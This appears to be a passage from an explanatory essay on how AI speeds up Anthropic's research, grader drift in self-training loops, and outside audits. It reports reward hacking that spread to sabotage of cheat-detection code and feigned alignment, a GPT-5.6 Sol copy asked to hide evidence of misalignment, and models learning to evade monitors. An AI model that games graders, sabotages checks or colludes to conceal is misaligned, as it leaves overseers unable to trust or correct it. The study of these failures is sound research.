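Anthropic's reports on how much AI speeds up its research show how limited the evidence can be. By the time of its February 2026 risk report, models scored near the maximum on the tests of autonomy. The company therefore judged their ability mainly from a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion.

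In its public risk report for August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of that report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still called it plausible that the real figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

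Later estimates didn't settle the matter. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That didn't establish a sustained doubling. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in November, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

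The disagreement comes from noisy data, choices of analysis and whether to count unreleased models, and none of this is evidence of drift. But when an estimate is 1.97 and the question is whether it has reached 2, even a small fault in the benchmarks could change the answer.

But drift would usually push that answer in the safer direction. When a loop's training score runs ahead of real performance, the model looks more capable than it is, so a threshold based on that score would trigger too early. A company would miss a threshold if the score understated the model's ability, for example because the grader rejects correct answers, the exam has run out of hard questions or the model deliberately underperforms. Those are real problems in testing, but the kind of drift researchers found in small models is a poor explanation for them.

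### When each model checks the next

A single faulty grader does limited damage if someone finds it before the next model trains. The risk is greater when the model that trained on the fault also helps to look for it. Suppose a grader accepts any program that ends early without an error. Claude learns to write such programs, and the company then uses that version of Claude to review the next set of graders. If Claude now treats early endings as normal, it approves more graders with the same fault, and its successor gets more practice at exploiting them.

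Anthropic itself writes that today's rare cases of misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what developers intend) could "compound as the models build their successors" until people lose control.

Automated systems already do most of the checking of Anthropic's own agents. About 30,000 of these agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An online monitor reviews every action before it happens, and that month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system reviews the records afterwards, flagging roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and passing about 50 of them to people. People couldn't read everything, so human oversight depends heavily on whether the system picks the right 50.

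A successor can also find faults that people or earlier models missed. Anthropic ran its Claude reviewer on past changes to its code and found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This is better evidence than a judge's rating because the bugs had caused real failures, so the reviewer's findings could be checked against known bugs.

Repeated checking helps more when different versions miss different bugs. If three versions each miss two-thirds of the bugs independently, only about 30% get past all three. If they all miss the same bugs, 67% still get through. Successive Claude models come from the same company and probably from similar data, so their errors are likely to overlap to some extent. Anthropic's retrospective test covers only one reviewer, so it can't show how much they overlap.

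### From cheating a grader to worse conduct

A model that learns to exploit graders might only get better at passing tests, or it might learn something more general about breaking rules. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. They knew these environments were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to end a Python program early with an exit code that the testing software treats as success.

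The model learned to cheat, as MacDiarmid and colleagues expected. It also cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims, though nobody had trained it to do so. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but it continued to misbehave in agent tasks.

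When the training prompt told the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. This suggests that the misconduct spread mainly because the model associated cheating with doing something forbidden, and less because of the cheating itself.

If so, the result applies to only some kinds of drift. A solver that learns to answer 15 because a majority vote chose the wrong label hasn't broken any instruction. A solver that gives the same stock answer to everything because votes reward agreement hasn't obviously broken one either. There is little reason to expect either to generalise to sabotage. The danger comes from graders with loopholes that the model recognises, and a loop that writes many graders with little human review could well produce more of them.

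The researchers also made cheating easy on purpose by supplying the tricks and choosing weak environments, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same thing would happen when a model trains on tasks it writes itself.

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat, and OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Together, these behaviours are consistent with a link between cheating and concealment but can't establish one. METR had no otherwise identical model trained without exploitable graders to compare it with, so the two behaviours may have separate causes.

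METR was somewhat reassured that the misconduct was so visible. OpenAI had avoided training against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions, and its monitoring had caught the incidents. METR worries more about a future model that shows much less misconduct, because training might have taught it to evade monitoring instead of removing the behaviour. METR thinks evaluators can't distinguish these two cases by testing a model before release unless they have deep access to the company's internal systems.

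### Would drift limit itself?

A company whose training weakens its model's real abilities ends up with a worse product. R-Zero's solver finished ten rounds more than 11 points below its base model, and a company would be very unlikely to release a model like that. Developers would see the loss by comparing the model with its previous version on almost any outside exam, and they could return to an earlier copy.

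This is a good reply to fears about collapse. It works less well if a model improves at most things but not in one hard-to-check area, because the product as a whole still gets better. It also doesn't cover cheating, which highly capable models can still do, as GPT-5.6 Sol shows.

Companies can also rely on customers, outside benchmarks and their own staff to catch drift. Customers are probably the hardest to fool, because they use models on problems the models didn't write, and they leave if the answers are bad. But they mostly see finished work, and they can't tell whether a model passes a company's internal safety tests for the right reasons.

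Stanford HAI (2026) reports that models now take only months to saturate public benchmarks that developers had expected to stay hard for years. Anthropic tracks its models with an adapted version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's version are internal, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes on the index, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Epoch AI finds that the best public models have advanced at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. METR's finding of faster progress depends partly on unreleased models, so the public index doesn't contradict it, but outsiders can't use that index to confirm it either.

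Staff opinion is a poor measure of how much faster a company is moving. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model let them work about 12 times as fast, while METR estimated that the company as a whole was progressing about twice as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to a whole company.

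Counting code has similar problems. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that if Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as before, AI coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa (2026) assumes that each line is as good and as concise as older code, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Drift would undermine that assumption, since a model that learned to satisfy weak tests would produce more code of lower quality. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

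Drift could also slow dangerous progress. A company that trains on wrong labels wastes computing power, and its model learns less from each round, which would delay harmful abilities along with useful ones. The small-model experiments support this argument, because drift in them usually ended with performance levelling off or falling.

METR's November estimate suggests that drift isn't slowing Anthropic much so far. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the company's acceleration, which would be hard to explain if AI-written code and tests were seriously damaging its training. But METR notes that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, and graders are most reliable on those. A model could make fast, real progress on them while some of its apparent progress on work that takes expert judgement to grade, such as safety research, wasn't real. This uneven outcome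 is more plausible than a general collapse, but it is still a conjecture about frontier companies.

### Who examines training data and graders

METR's work at Anthropic examined training more closely than a test of a finished model does. Over eleven weeks, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR's published list of what it saw includes many metrics on reinforcement learning and on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. But METR was studying how fast the models were improving and how much AI contributed to that. A metric such as average reward can't show whether labels are right, just as R-Zero's reward curve couldn't.

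Outsiders can check little of this work. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help other developers go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

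OpenAI had similar power over the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. It could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review didn't change METR's conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR's other work at Anthropic in 2026 also did not examine the training tasks. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Featured Research* page lists an exercise in which its staff tried to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its agents. These projects test a company's reasoning and defences, but they don't establish how many of the labels in its training data are wrong.

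Anthropic also plans to bring in independent evaluators to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics. McCandlish describes this commitment as separate from METR's project. The evaluators' duties could cover graders but don't have to.

The White House accord that Donald Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. Illinois, by contrast, has an audit law. In either case, an audit that only checks whether a company follows its written safety procedures would miss faulty graders unless those procedures cover them.

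An audit of training data wouldn't have to reveal much about how a company builds its models. An outside team could draw 200 training tasks at random, have experts solve them and compare the answers with the labels. It could also run a set of known cheats against the graders. It would need to publish only the share of wrong labels and the share of graders that accepted a cheat. With 200 tasks, the share of wrong labels would be accurate to within about seven percentage points. Having experts solve tasks that take several days each would be expensive, so for those the auditors might have to check the company's reference solutions instead.
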